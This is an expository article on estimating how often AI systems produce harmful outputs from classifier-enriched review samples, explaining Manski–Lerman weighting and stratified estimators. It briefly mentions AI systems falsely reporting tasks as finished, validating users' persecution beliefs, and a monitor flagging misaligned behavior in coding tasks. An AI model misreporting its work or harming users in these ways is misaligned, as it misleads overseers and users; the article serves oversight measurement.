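# Estimating how often an AI system produces harmful outputs from review samples enriched by a classifier: the Manski–Lerman weighting correction

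## The harm rate and why a sample of flagged transcripts misstates it

Companies that run AI systems want to know how often those systems produce harmful outputs, such as instructions for violence or a false report that a task is finished. They cannot read all the traffic, so they estimate the rate from a sample. Because harmful outputs are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any. To find more, a company can run a classifier over the traffic and send reviewers far more flagged transcripts than a random sample would contain. Reviewers then find many harmful outputs, but the proportion in their sample no longer matches the proportion in the traffic.

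A standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample in survey statistics is to give some cases more weight than others. In 1977, the economist Charles Manski and the transportation researcher Steven Lerman worked out such weights for samples that select people according to the choice being studied. Whether such weights can recover the rate of harm in all traffic depends on definitions that are easy to leave vague.

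### What the rate is a rate of

A *transcript* is one recorded exchange with an AI system. A reviewer reads it and gives it a *harm label*, yes or no, under a written definition that stays fixed throughout. The *harm rate* is the share of all transcripts in a population that are harmful under that definition. If the population has $N$ transcripts, and $y_i$ is 1 when transcript $i$ is harmful and 0 when it is not, the harm rate is

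$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

A harm rate also needs a defined population. The *frame* is the complete list of transcripts from which the developer draws the sample, and the estimate applies only to that list. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, enterprise customers, traffic through the developer interface and the coding agent Codex. They also dropped every conversation with a file attached, because their pipeline could not handle those. Their rates, they say, best represent this filtered traffic.

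Exclusions like these can change the measured rate a lot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found moderate or severe potential in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. Excluding the software conversations would raise the overall rate without any change in how the system behaves.

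### Messages, conversations and users

The developer also has to decide whether to measure the harm rate per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose 1,000 people each hold ten conversations in a week, with ten AI replies in each, and 20 of the 100,000 replies are harmful. The rate per message is 0.02%. If all 20 replies fell in two conversations held by one person, the rate per conversation is also 0.02% and the rate per user is 0.1%. If they fell in 20 conversations held by 20 different people, the rate per conversation is 0.2% and the rate per user is 2%. The rate per message is the same in both cases, so estimating how many people received harmful replies also requires knowing how those replies are distributed across users.

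Published figures show the same gap between users and messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users but 0.03% of messages. These figures describe the state of the users, not the rate of harmful output. For suicide, the company reported 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other is not very informative.

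Other units are in use. Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and report severe potential for distorting a user's grasp of reality in 0.076% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts tasks: in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 (0.063%) for serious misaligned behavior. The two percentages look alike, but they measure different things over different denominators. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, count views. If item $j$ received $C_j$ views and $Y_j$ is 1 when it breaks the rules, their measure is

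$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j},$$

so a forbidden image that nobody saw adds nothing, and one that a million people saw adds a great deal. That suits a platform where one post reaches many people. A private chat usually has an audience of one, and the case for weighting by views is weaker there.

The developer has to choose the unit before sampling, because the unit determines what is drawn and with what probability. The unit drawn can differ from the unit reported on. In an example from Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling*, a survey about newborns might draw households, question a parent and report on babies. Statisticians therefore define the population, the frame and the units together. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from the eligible traffic and graded the reply to each, so a conversation with 50 eligible turns had 50 chances of entering their sample, and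 a conversation with one had one. This works for a rate per turn, but reporting the same draw as a share of *conversations*, without adjusting for length, would over-represent the long ones. Long conversations may well be worse. In one of the most severe patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude validated users' beliefs about persecution over roughly 30 to 50 or more exchanges.

The labeling rule is part of the same decision. In its standard evaluations, OpenAI grades only the final response in a conversation, but it grades every response in long simulated conversations about mental health. If a developer samples whole conversations and reviewers grade only the last reply, harm in earlier replies goes uncounted. Settling the unit and the labeling rule before seeing the results also prevents the developer from picking whichever unit gives the smallest percentage.

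### One week of traffic

Suppose a developer has a frame of 1,000,000 transcripts from one week and counts harm by transcript. A classifier has recorded a *flag*, its yes or no verdict, for each one before any review. The flag marks a transcript as suspicious but is not the harm label, and a reviewer may well disagree with it. Dobi and colleagues also keep the two separate. Their classifier's risk score affects which items the sample includes but never serves as the verdict on an item.

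The flag divides the frame into two *strata*, groups of transcripts that the developer samples at different rates. Within each stratum, the developer picks transcripts at random. We assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Stratum | Transcripts in the week | Reviewed | Found harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 201 |

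The *inclusion probability* of a transcript is the chance, fixed by the sampling design, that it goes to review. For a flagged transcript it is 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. For an unflagged one it is 1,000 in 990,000, or about 0.1%. A flagged transcript was 99 times as likely to reach a reviewer, so this is an *enriched sample*, in which flagged transcripts are deliberately over-represented. It is still a probability sample, a term Statistics Canada uses only for designs in which all units have "known and positive inclusion probabilities". Every transcript had some chance of review, and the developer knows what that chance was.

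The raw share of harmful transcripts in the review sample overstates the harm rate for the whole week. Reviewers found 201 harmful transcripts among 2,000, or 10.05%. Applied to the whole week, that share would mean 100,500 harmful transcripts. The classifier flagged only 10,000, so even if all of those were harmful, another 90,500 would have to be among the unflagged transcripts. That would be about 9% of the unflagged transcripts, but reviewers found harm in only one in a thousand of those they read.

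What went wrong is the mix. The raw share is an average of the two strata in the proportions in which the reviewers read them:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{2{,}000}\times 20\% \;+\; \frac{1{,}000}{2{,}000}\times 0.1\% \;=\; 10.05\%.$$

The developer chose to make flagged transcripts half of the review sample, although they are only 1% of the traffic. If the reviewers had read 1,900 flagged transcripts and 100 unflagged ones, and the share of harm within each stratum had stayed the same, the raw share would have been about 19%. With 100 flagged and 1,900 unflagged, it would have been about 1.1%. The traffic, the classifier and the definition of harm are the same in every case. Because the raw share depends on the mix of transcripts the developer chose, it is not an estimate of the harm rate.

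*Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, an essay the Deming Institute put online in 2020, illustrates the problem with a shopper who judges a container of apples by its top layer. This is reasonable if the apples are well mixed, but misleading if the grocer has put the best ones on top. A classifier introduces the opposite bias because it tends to select the worst transcripts, which makes the sample look worse than the whole.

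Two other percentages in the example could be mistaken for the harm rate. The first is the 1% of traffic that the classifier flagged. This figure includes harmless transcripts and misses harmful ones, since 800 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts that reviewers read were harmless and one of the unflagged ones was harmful. The second is the 20% of flagged transcripts found to be harmful, which applies only to the flagged stratum. This many false alarms does not mean that the classifier is broken. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test that catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy would flag 99 sick people and about 10,000 healthy ones.

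Williams and colleagues' data show that a selected sample can misstate the ranking of harms and their trend over time, as well as their level. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real traffic because they had previously made a model misbehave. On these, the model GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment 21.0% of the time. In production the rate was 63.4 per 100,000 assistant turns, or 0.063%, more than 300 times lower. Dividing every category's rate by 300 would not correct the sample, because the categories also rank differently. Sexual content was more common than harassment in production, at 110.2 per 100,000, yet the model failed on only 6.7% of the challenging prompts in that category. Assistance with violent wrongdoing became rarer in production between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while its failure rate on the challenging prompts went up. Picking prompts for their past failures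 is a stronger form of selection than drawing at random from flagged transcripts, and OpenAI warns in its system card that error rates on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

### Why anyone enriches

The raw share of harmful transcripts in a plain random sample needs no correction, but the sample contains few of them. If the harm rate is 0.3%, a random sample of 2,000 transcripts holds about six harmful ones on average, and usually between two and eleven. The estimate could then fall anywhere from 0.1% to 0.55%, too wide a range to tell whether last month's fix worked. The developer can also learn little from six transcripts about what the harm looks like. The enriched sample yielded 201 harmful transcripts for the same amount of reading, and the developer would have to review 67,000 randomly drawn transcripts to expect that many.

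Published harm rates are often below 0.3%. At the harassment rate for GPT-5.4, a random sample of 2,000 turns would contain one or two cases on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that one case in 100,000 random conversations corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but that the true rate must be about 0.003% for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. The rate needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a sample of 2,000 transcripts may easily miss any harm rarer than 0.15%.

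Enrichment is somewhat less necessary when a language model can label conversations cheaply. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, used a language model to do the grading, and drew their production samples uniformly. A developer who can pay for labeling on that scale, and who trusts the model's labels, can do the same for harms as common as harassment and has no enrichment to correct for. But human reviewers cannot read that many conversations, and some harms are too rare to measure this way even with a model. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. For such cases they suggest skewing the sample toward misbehavior and then correcting for the bias. Dobi and colleagues already do something similar every day at Pinterest. They also label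 with a language model, but they still oversample risky content because a uniform sample can contain too few violations to give a stable daily estimate.

The developer who found 201 harmful transcripts out of 2,000 needs to know whether weights can correct for the enrichment and turn those counts into a rate for the whole million. The developer also needs to know what information the correction requires. Each transcript's chance of review might be enough, or the correction might also require some knowledge of how common harm is, which is what the developer is using the sample to estimate.

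## What Manski and Lerman's weights correct, and what they must be told first

In the 1970s, transportation planners were modeling how commuters' choice between driving and public transit depends on features of the person and the trip, such as income, fare and travel time. The natural sample for fitting such a model is a random set of commuters, but interviewing them at home is expensive. Manski and Lerman (1977) pointed out that surveying transit users at the station and drivers at the parking lot often costs less, and they expected similar savings wherever people who made the same choice gather, such as students at schools and patients at hospitals. *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* shows how to fit the model to these cheaper samples.

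This is *choice-based sampling*, in which the interviewer selects people by the outcome that the model is supposed to explain. The share of transit riders in the sample then depends on how many interviews took place at the station, so it can't be used to estimate how many people in the city ride. A developer whose reviewers read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts has much the same problem. Researchers often sample by outcome because the outcome is rare, which is also why the developer oversamples flagged transcripts. *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models* (Imbens, 1992) gives rare diseases as an example.

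### How the weights work

Imbens's notation makes the correction easy to follow. Let $i$ be a person's choice and $x$ the explanatory variables, meaning whatever the planner knows about the person and the trip. The model $P(i \mid x, \theta)$ gives the probability that someone with features $x$ chooses $i$, and $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters that the planner wants to estimate. If $r(x)$ describes how common each $x$ is in the population, the joint density of choices and features is

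$$f(i,x) = P(i \mid x,\theta)\, r(x).$$

For each choice $i$, the method needs $Q(i)$, the share of the *population* that chooses $i$, and $H(i)$, the share of the *sample* that chose $i$. Suppose 10% of a city's commuters ride transit and 90% drive, and the planner interviews 500 of each. Then $Q$ is 0.1 for transit and 0.9 for driving, while $H$ is 0.5 for both.

To see what the sampling does, imagine the planner picking a choice $i$ with probability $H(i)$ and then a random person among those who made it. Within that group, the density of $x$ is $f(i,x)/Q(i)$. The density of the sample is therefore

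$$g(i,x) = \frac{H(i)}{Q(i)}\, f(i,x).$$

Transit riders of every kind appear five times as often as they would in a random sample, and drivers appear a little over half as often. Within each group, the mix of people is the same as in a random sample.

With a random sample, the planner could fit the model by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the $\theta$ that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice this means maximizing the sum of $\ln P(i_n \mid x_n, \theta)$ over the people in the sample. As the sample grows, the average of these terms approaches its expectation in the population, and that expectation is highest at the true $\theta$. In a choice-based sample the average approaches a different expectation, in which each choice counts $H(i)/Q(i)$ times too much:

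$$E_g[\ln P] = \sum_i \int \frac{H(i)}{Q(i)}\, f(i,x)\, \ln P(i \mid x,\theta)\, dx.$$

The $\theta$ that maximizes this is generally the wrong one. Manski and Lerman's remedy is to multiply each person's term by $Q(i)/H(i)$, which cancels the distortion:

$$E_g\!\left[\frac{Q(i)}{H(i)} \ln P\right] = \sum_i \int \frac{Q(i)}{H(i)}\,\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)}\, f(i,x)\, \ln P(i \mid x,\theta)\, dx = E_f[\ln P].$$

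In the city example, each transit rider gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each driver a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The 500 riders then count as 100 people and the 500 drivers as 900, as in a random sample of 1,000.

Economists call the result *weighted exogenous sample maximum likelihood*, or WESML. In an *exogenous* sample, a person's chance of selection depends only on the explanatory variables, for instance because the planner interviewed more people in one district than in another. Ordinary maximum likelihood works for such samples. WESML adds weights to the same formula so that it works for samples that are not exogenous, so Arellano (2014) has some reason to call the name confusing in *Econometrics of Survey Data*.

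The method was practical because it required only minor revisions to existing programs. Lerman and Manski (1976) had already told planners, in *Alternative Sampling Procedures for Calibrating Disaggregate Choice Models*, that with such revisions they could fit models to on-board surveys and roadside interviews.

One thing those programs report does need replacing, namely the standard errors. The usual formula reads the precision of an estimate from the curvature of the log-likelihood. Multiplying a person's term by $w$ multiplies its curvature by $w$, but it multiplies the variance of its gradient by $w^2$, so the usual formula no longer holds. An easy way to see the problem is to multiply every weight by ten. The usual formula would then report a tenth of the variance, although nobody has interviewed anyone new. choicer's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, the guide to a current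 software package for choice models, recommends the robust or "sandwich" variance instead:

$$V = A^{-1} B A^{-1},$$

where $A$ is the weighted curvature and $B$ is the sum of the squared gradients, each multiplied by its squared weight. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves $V$ unchanged.

### Without weights, a logit model gets only the level wrong

For a yes-or-no outcome, the most common choice model is the *logit*, which makes the logarithm of the odds a straight-line function of $x$:

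$$\ln \frac{P(1 \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)} = \alpha + \beta x .$$

Choice-based sampling multiplies the odds at every value of $x$ by the same number, so in the sample the relationship becomes

$$\ln \frac{g(1 \mid x)}{g(0 \mid x)} = \left[\alpha + \ln \frac{H(1)/Q(1)}{H(0)/Q(0)}\right] + \beta x .$$

Ignoring the sampling design distorts only the intercept $\alpha$. The estimate of the slope $\beta$, which measures how strongly $x$ is related to the outcome, is still correct. Manski and Lerman's paper already contains this result, and Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, presents it as a special case of a more general theorem about weighting.

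In one of Imbens's simulations, the true intercept is 1.31, the true slope is 1.00 and 75% of the population makes the first choice, but each sample of 200 is split evenly between the two choices. Over 200 simulated samples, the intercept and slope estimates averaged 0.21 and 1.03 when the design was ignored, and 1.31 and 1.02 with WESML. The unweighted intercept was therefore off by −1.10, which is almost exactly the error the formula predicts, the logarithm of one third.

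Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, proved that the property fails in general for a wider family of choice models. They also drew 100 samples from a synthetic population of about 500,000 Swiss travelers, heavily over-representing train passengers, and fitted a model from that family without correcting for the sampling design. Most of the estimates, including slopes, differed significantly from the true values.

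The logit result is more useful to a transportation planner than to someone measuring harm. The planner mostly wants the slopes, which show how riders respond to fares and travel times, but the harm rate depends on the intercept. From a sample sorted by harm, a developer could learn that the odds of harm double when a conversation passes 50 messages and still not know whether harm occurs once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

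### If the "choice" is harm, the answer is whatever went in

The developer cannot apply the method directly with "harmful" and "harmless" in place of "transit" and "car", because the weights would require the population harm rate, which is what the developer set out to estimate. The weight for a harmful transcript would be that rate divided by the share of harmful transcripts in the sample.

The circularity is exact, and a model with only an intercept shows it most clearly. Such a model assigns every transcript the same probability of harm, $p$, and the estimate of $p$ is the estimated harm rate. Write $Q$ for the population share of harm that the developer supplies and $H$ for the share that reviewers found in a sample of $n$. The sample contains $nH$ harmful transcripts, each with weight $Q/H$, and $n(1-H)$ harmless ones, each with weight $(1-Q)/(1-H)$. The weighted log-likelihood is

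$$nH\,\frac{Q}{H}\ln p + n(1-H)\,\frac{1-Q}{1-H}\ln(1-p) = n\left[\,Q \ln p + (1-Q)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

$H$ cancels, which removes everything the reviewers found. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Q/p = (1-Q)/(1-p)$, whose only solution is $p = Q$.

In the running example, reviewers found 201 harmful transcripts among 2,000, so $H$ is 0.1005. A developer who tries three guesses at the harm rate gets the following results.

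| Harm rate supplied | Weight, harmful | Weight, harmless | Harm rate estimated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.00995 | 1.1106 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.0995 | 1.1006 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.4975 | 1.0561 | 5% |

Adding explanatory variables does not help, because fitting a weighted logit with an intercept makes the weighted average of the predicted probabilities equal the weighted share of harmful transcripts, which is again $Q$. The choicer guide shows the same behavior in a more elaborate model of a choice among four options. In its simulated population, the options have shares of 35.5%, 15.0%, 33.0% and 16.5%, and the sample contains 300 choices of each. The unweighted model predicts shares close to 25% for all four. The weighted model predicts 35.8%, 14.9%, 33.0% and 16.3%, close to the population shares from which the program calculated the weights.

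Imbens notes that early studies such as Manski and Lerman's 1977 paper dealt only with the case where the population shares "are known exactly". That assumption is often reasonable for commuting, because the planner has ticket sales and traffic counts but lacks $\theta$. Without an outside count, even travel researchers cannot compute the weights. For example, the choicer package includes a survey of intercity travel that over-represented the less popular modes, but it provides no weights because the data contain no population shares. Users have to find the shares elsewhere, and the software then treats them as fixed, so the standard errors don't reflect any error in them.

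### Better estimators do not remove the problem

WESML wastes information in two ways. Researchers oversample a rare choice to learn more about it, but the method then gives those extra observations small weights. Arellano adds that it does not reconcile the known population shares with the shares that the fitted model predicts. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, constructed an estimator that is *efficient*, meaning roughly that no comparable method is more precise in large samples. Cosslett's estimators proved hard to compute, and Imbens found one that is equally efficient and easier to use. In the simulation with a true intercept of 1.31, the intercept estimates had a standard deviation of 0.18 under WESML and 0.08 under Imbens's method. The two methods did equally well on the slope.

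Imbens's estimator can also treat the population shares as unknown and estimate them along with everything else, but this does not always work. In a footnote, Imbens shows that it fails for a yes-or-no logit with an intercept when the groups sampled are exactly the two outcomes. Many combinations of $Q$ and the intercept then fit the data equally well, and collecting more data would not show which is right. With models other than the logit, the assumed shape of the probability curve is sometimes enough to determine $Q$. That would be a weak basis for a published harm rate, because a different and equally plausible curve could give a different rate.

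In *Advanced Econometrics*, Amemiya explains Cosslett's intuition that a researcher can estimate the ratio of two outcomes' population shares if some part of the sample contains both outcomes in their natural proportions. A sample made up of one group of riders and one group of drivers has no such part, but adding a random draw from the whole population provides one.

### Shares and sampling rates

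Hosek states in the abstract that weighted choice-based samples can give consistent estimates of the share of a population making a particular choice. This need not contradict the circularity result, because a researcher can calculate the weights from either the population shares or the rate at which people with each outcome entered the sample.

Imbens and Lancaster, in *Efficient estimation and stratified sampling*, describe a design that separates the two. The researcher draws a unit at random, finds out which group $s$ it belongs to, and keeps it with a probability $P_s$ fixed in advance. The share of group $s$ in the resulting sample is

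$$H_s = \frac{P_s Q_s}{\sum_t P_t Q_t}.$$

A researcher who knows every $P_s$ and observes every $H_s$ can turn this around and solve for the population shares:

$$Q_s = \frac{H_s / P_s}{\sum_t H_t / P_t}.$$

Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful transcripts, kept at a rate of 1 in 10, and 999 harmless ones, kept at a rate of 1 in 1,000. They represent 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless transcripts, so the harm rate is 0.1%. This calculation uses only the sample counts and the two sampling rates, so it doesn't require knowing the harm rate in advance.

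A developer cannot use this design to sample on harm, because keeping harmful transcripts at one rate and harmless ones at another would require reviewing every transcript drawn before making the selection. The developer could then estimate the harm rate from those reviews without weights.

The developer also can't work out the rates afterward from the design alone. In the running example, a harmful transcript had a 10% chance of review if the classifier flagged it and about a 0.1% chance if not. The share of all harmful transcripts that reached a reviewer therefore depends on the classifier's *recall*, the share of harmful transcripts that it flags. If recall is 90%, about 9% of harmful transcripts go to review, and if it is 30%, about 3% do. The developer can't know the recall without an estimate of how many harmful transcripts the classifier missed.

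Economists have the same problem when they study who enters a training program using samples with unknown weights. According to *A Note on Adapting Propensity Score Matching and Selection Models*, they often cannot consistently estimate the probability that someone enters, but the odds they estimate still rank people correctly. A developer who doesn't know the weights might be able to rank transcripts by risk, but not estimate how common harm is.

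### Weighting by the flag

The developer can avoid the circularity by defining the groups with the flag, which the logs already contain for every transcript. If $Q$ is the share of transcripts that the classifier *flagged*, the developer can simply count it: 10,000 in 1,000,000, or 1%. The other 99% are unflagged. Each stratum makes up half of the review sample, so $H$ is 0.5 for both, and the weights are

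$$w_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.02, \qquad w_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{0.99}{0.5} = 1.98 .$$

| Stratum | Reviewed | Found harmful | Weight | Weighted harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 4.00 |
| Unflagged | 1,000 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Total | 2,000 | 201 | | 5.98 |

The weights of all 2,000 reviewed transcripts add up to 2,000, so the estimated harm rate is 5.98/2,000, or 0.299%. The raw share of 10.05% was more than 30 times too high.

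This time the developer supplies the share of traffic that is flagged, 1%, and estimates a different quantity, the share that is harmful, at 0.299%. The estimate now depends on what the reviewers found. If they had found two harmful transcripts among the unflagged ones instead of one, it would have been 0.398%, and if they had found none, it would have been 0.2%. A single transcript moves the estimate by about a third, so the interval around 0.299% must be wide. The method is still circular in that it reproduces the supplied figure, but this is now harmless. The weighted share of flagged transcripts in the sample is 1,000 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 1%, matching the logs.

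Cosslett's intuition also explains why this works. Because the developer sampled at random within each stratum, the share of harmful transcripts in the flagged sample matches the share among all flagged transcripts, and the same holds for unflagged transcripts. The enrichment changed only the ratio of flagged to unflagged transcripts, and the developer needs only the logs to recover the original ratio.

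The weighted figure is also the ordinary stratified estimate from survey statistics, as Arellano shows for weighted means in general. Let $n_s$ be the number of transcripts reviewed in stratum $s$ and $\bar{y}_s$ the share of them found harmful. Since $H_s = n_s/n$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \frac{Q_s}{H_s}\, n_s \bar{y}_s = \sum_s Q_s\, \bar{y}_s .$$

In the example, the right-hand side is

$$0.01 \times 20\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% = 0.2\% + 0.099\% = 0.299\%.$$

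The developer can do the same sum in whole transcripts. If 20% of the flagged transcripts and 0.1% of the unflagged ones are harmful, there are 2,000 + 990 = 2,990 harmful transcripts in a million. The weights can also be converted to whole transcripts. In a plain random sample of 2,000, each transcript would represent 500 in the week's traffic. With the weights, a flagged transcript represents 0.02 × 500 = 10 and an unflagged one represents 1.98 × 500 = 990. These are one divided by the inclusion probabilities of 10% and about 0.1%.

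A developer who only wants the overall rate needs very little of Manski and Lerman's theory, because the stratified average gives the same number more simply. That average requires known chances of review, but not a good classifier. WESML becomes useful when the developer also wants to fit a model, for example of how the probability of harm varies with topic, language or conversation length.

### When a model needs the weights and when it does not

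Whether such a model needs the weights depends on its explanatory variables. If the sampling depends only on those variables, the sample is exogenous and the researcher can leave the weights out. If the sampling depends on the outcome in a way those variables do not account for, the sample is *endogenous* and the weights are essential. Sampling on the same classifier flag can therefore be exogenous for one model and endogenous for another.

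Suppose first that a developer trains a model to predict the reviewer's verdict from the *whole transcript*. The classifier computed its flag from the same text, so the flag adds no information. Transcripts with a given text are therefore as likely to be harmful in the enriched sample as in the traffic. The flag counts as exogenous, and unweighted fitting gives consistent estimates.

That conclusion assumes the model can represent the true relationship. Arellano shows that a straight-line approximation to a curved relationship needs weights even when the strata depend only on the explanatory variables, because the line fits best where the data are densest, and the sampling changes where that is. If a harm model were fitted to the enriched sample without weights, half the data it was fitted to would be flagged transcripts, which are 1% of the traffic.

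Now suppose the model uses only the topic of the conversation. Within a topic, flagged transcripts are much more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones, and reviewers read a far larger share of them. Suppose 100,000 of the week's transcripts are about medical questions, the classifier flagged 2,000 of them, and the harm rate in each stratum is the same for medical transcripts as for all transcripts. The true rate for medical transcripts is then 498 in 100,000, or about 0.5%. The review sample would contain about 200 flagged and 99 unflagged medical transcripts, of which about 40 would be harmful, so an unweighted model would estimate the rate at around 13%. The flag is endogenous for this model, as it would be for one that used only the type of user, so the developer has to weight the sample.

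The overall harm rate needs weights in both cases, because it is an average over the traffic and not a relationship within it:

$$R = \int P(\text{harm} \mid x)\, r(x)\, dx .$$

Even a perfect model of $P(\text{harm} \mid x)$ does not show how common each kind of transcript is. $r(x)$ describes that mix, and enrichment deliberately changes it. If a developer averaged the perfect model's predictions over the 2,000 reviewed transcripts without weights, the answer would again be about 10%. In *What Are We Weighting For?*, Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015) recommend weighting when estimating a descriptive statistic about a population if the sample would otherwise fail to represent that population. They find that the case for weighting is often weaker than researchers suppose when the aim is to estimate causal effects.

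## Checking that the correction applies to flagged transcripts

The weighted estimate is right on average for any classifier, good or bad, provided that the developer draws and labels the sample properly. The developer therefore does not need to validate the classifier before trusting the estimate of 0.299%, even though most of the transcripts that the classifier flagged in the running example were harmless.

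### Why the classifier's accuracy does not matter

Treat the week's traffic as fixed, including each transcript's flag and its $y_i$, which is 1 if the transcript is harmful. Chance enters only through the draw. Let $I_i$ be 1 if transcript $i$ goes to review and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability. The developer counts each harmful transcript that reviewers find as $1/\pi_i$ transcripts, so the estimated number of harmful transcripts is

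$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{I_i\, y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The average value of $I_i$, over all the samples that the design could produce, is $\pi_i$. Therefore

$$E[\hat{T}] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E[I_i]\, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i\, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i ,$$

which is the true number of harmful transcripts. Dividing by $N$ gives the harm rate. Statisticians call $\hat{T}$ the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, and they call it *unbiased* because it is neither too high nor too low on average.

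These lines don't use the classifier's accuracy. The flag affects $\pi_i$, because the developer uses it to decide how many transcripts of each kind to review, but $\pi_i$ cancels whatever its value. Suppose the week contains 2,990 harmful transcripts, and compare the classifier in the example with two bad ones that also flag 10,000 transcripts. One flags at random, and the other never flags a harmful transcript.

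| Classifier | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, unflagged | Average finds, flagged | Average finds, unflagged | Average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As in the example | 2,000 | 990 | 200 | 1.00 | 2,990 |
| Flags at random | 30 | 2,960 | 3 | 2.99 | 2,990 |
| Flags only harmless transcripts | 0 | 2,990 | 0 | 3.02 | 2,990 |

Each harmful transcript found among the flagged ones counts as 10, and each one found among the unflagged ones counts as 990. The average estimate is 2,990 every time. With the better classifier, reviewers get about 200 harmful transcripts to study instead of three or six. The estimate is also more precise. When Dobi and colleagues degraded their risk score in a simulation, the intervals widened but no noticeable bias appeared.

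Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the same idea on data where the true accuracy was known. They sorted language models' answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions into strata by the model's stated confidence, which was often inaccurate, with several models strongly overconfident. They then simulated audits in which a reviewer checks only a random sample from each stratum, repeating the draw 5,000 times at each of five sample sizes. For GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.54%, the weighted estimates had almost no bias at any sample size.

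Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proved a related result in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* for social scientists who label documents with a language model and then fit a regression to the labels. Their method combines the model's labels with a smaller set from experts. It gives valid results "even when surrogates [the model's labels] are arbitrarily biased", because the researcher controls each document's chance of being labeled by an expert.

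The estimate is right on average, but it can still be wrong in a single week. In the running example, about 37% of possible samples contain no harmful unflagged transcripts, and those samples give an estimate that is too low.

Weighting can also raise an estimate. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that use software tools, has a model judge sort responses into four categories, two of which count as harmful. A human labeled 83 of the responses and found 40 of them harmful, or 48%. But the judge had considered a far larger share of those 83 harmless than of the full set of 16,822. After weighting each category by its true frequency, the estimated harmful share was 82.5%, compared with 94.8% from the judge's labels alone. The judge doesn't have to be right, because the human labels correct its errors, but the benchmark's developer has to pick the cases at random within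 each category and from the same population that the weights describe. The human check was in Portuguese, and the paper cautions that it does not establish how well the judge does in other languages.

### What has to be true, and how to check it

**Every transcript in the frame needs a known, non-zero chance of review.** If a transcript's chance of review, $\pi_i$, is zero, it can never enter the sample, and the estimate will miss any harm in it however large the sample is. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) gives two common causes. Some units may be missing from the frame, like households without internet in a web survey, or the researcher may deliberately exclude units on one side of a cut-off.

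Reviewing only flagged transcripts is a cut-off of this kind. In the example it would give an average estimate of 0.2%, because the 990 harmful transcripts the classifier missed would have no chance of being counted. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, says many moderation systems work this way, with a model scoring every item and only the riskiest going to a reviewer. Sending reviewers the 1,000 highest-scoring flagged transcripts, instead of a random 1,000, causes the same problem within the flagged stratum. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, note that rules which strictly prioritize some cases need a "positive sampling floor", a minimum chance of selection for everything else.

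A classifier may time out or fail on an unusual file, leaving the transcript without a flag. A program that samples from a list of flagged transcripts and a list of unflagged ones will never pick that transcript, because it is on neither list. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned, reports that YouTube has a separate stratum for videos with "no score available", and that these videos often lack a score because someone uploaded them just before the draw. Dobi and colleagues instead give unscored items a typical score, such as the day's median, so that these items can still be selected.

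Checking this condition is mostly bookkeeping. The sampling program should save an inclusion probability for every transcript in the frame, including those it did not pick. None of them should be zero, and together they should add up to the planned sample size:

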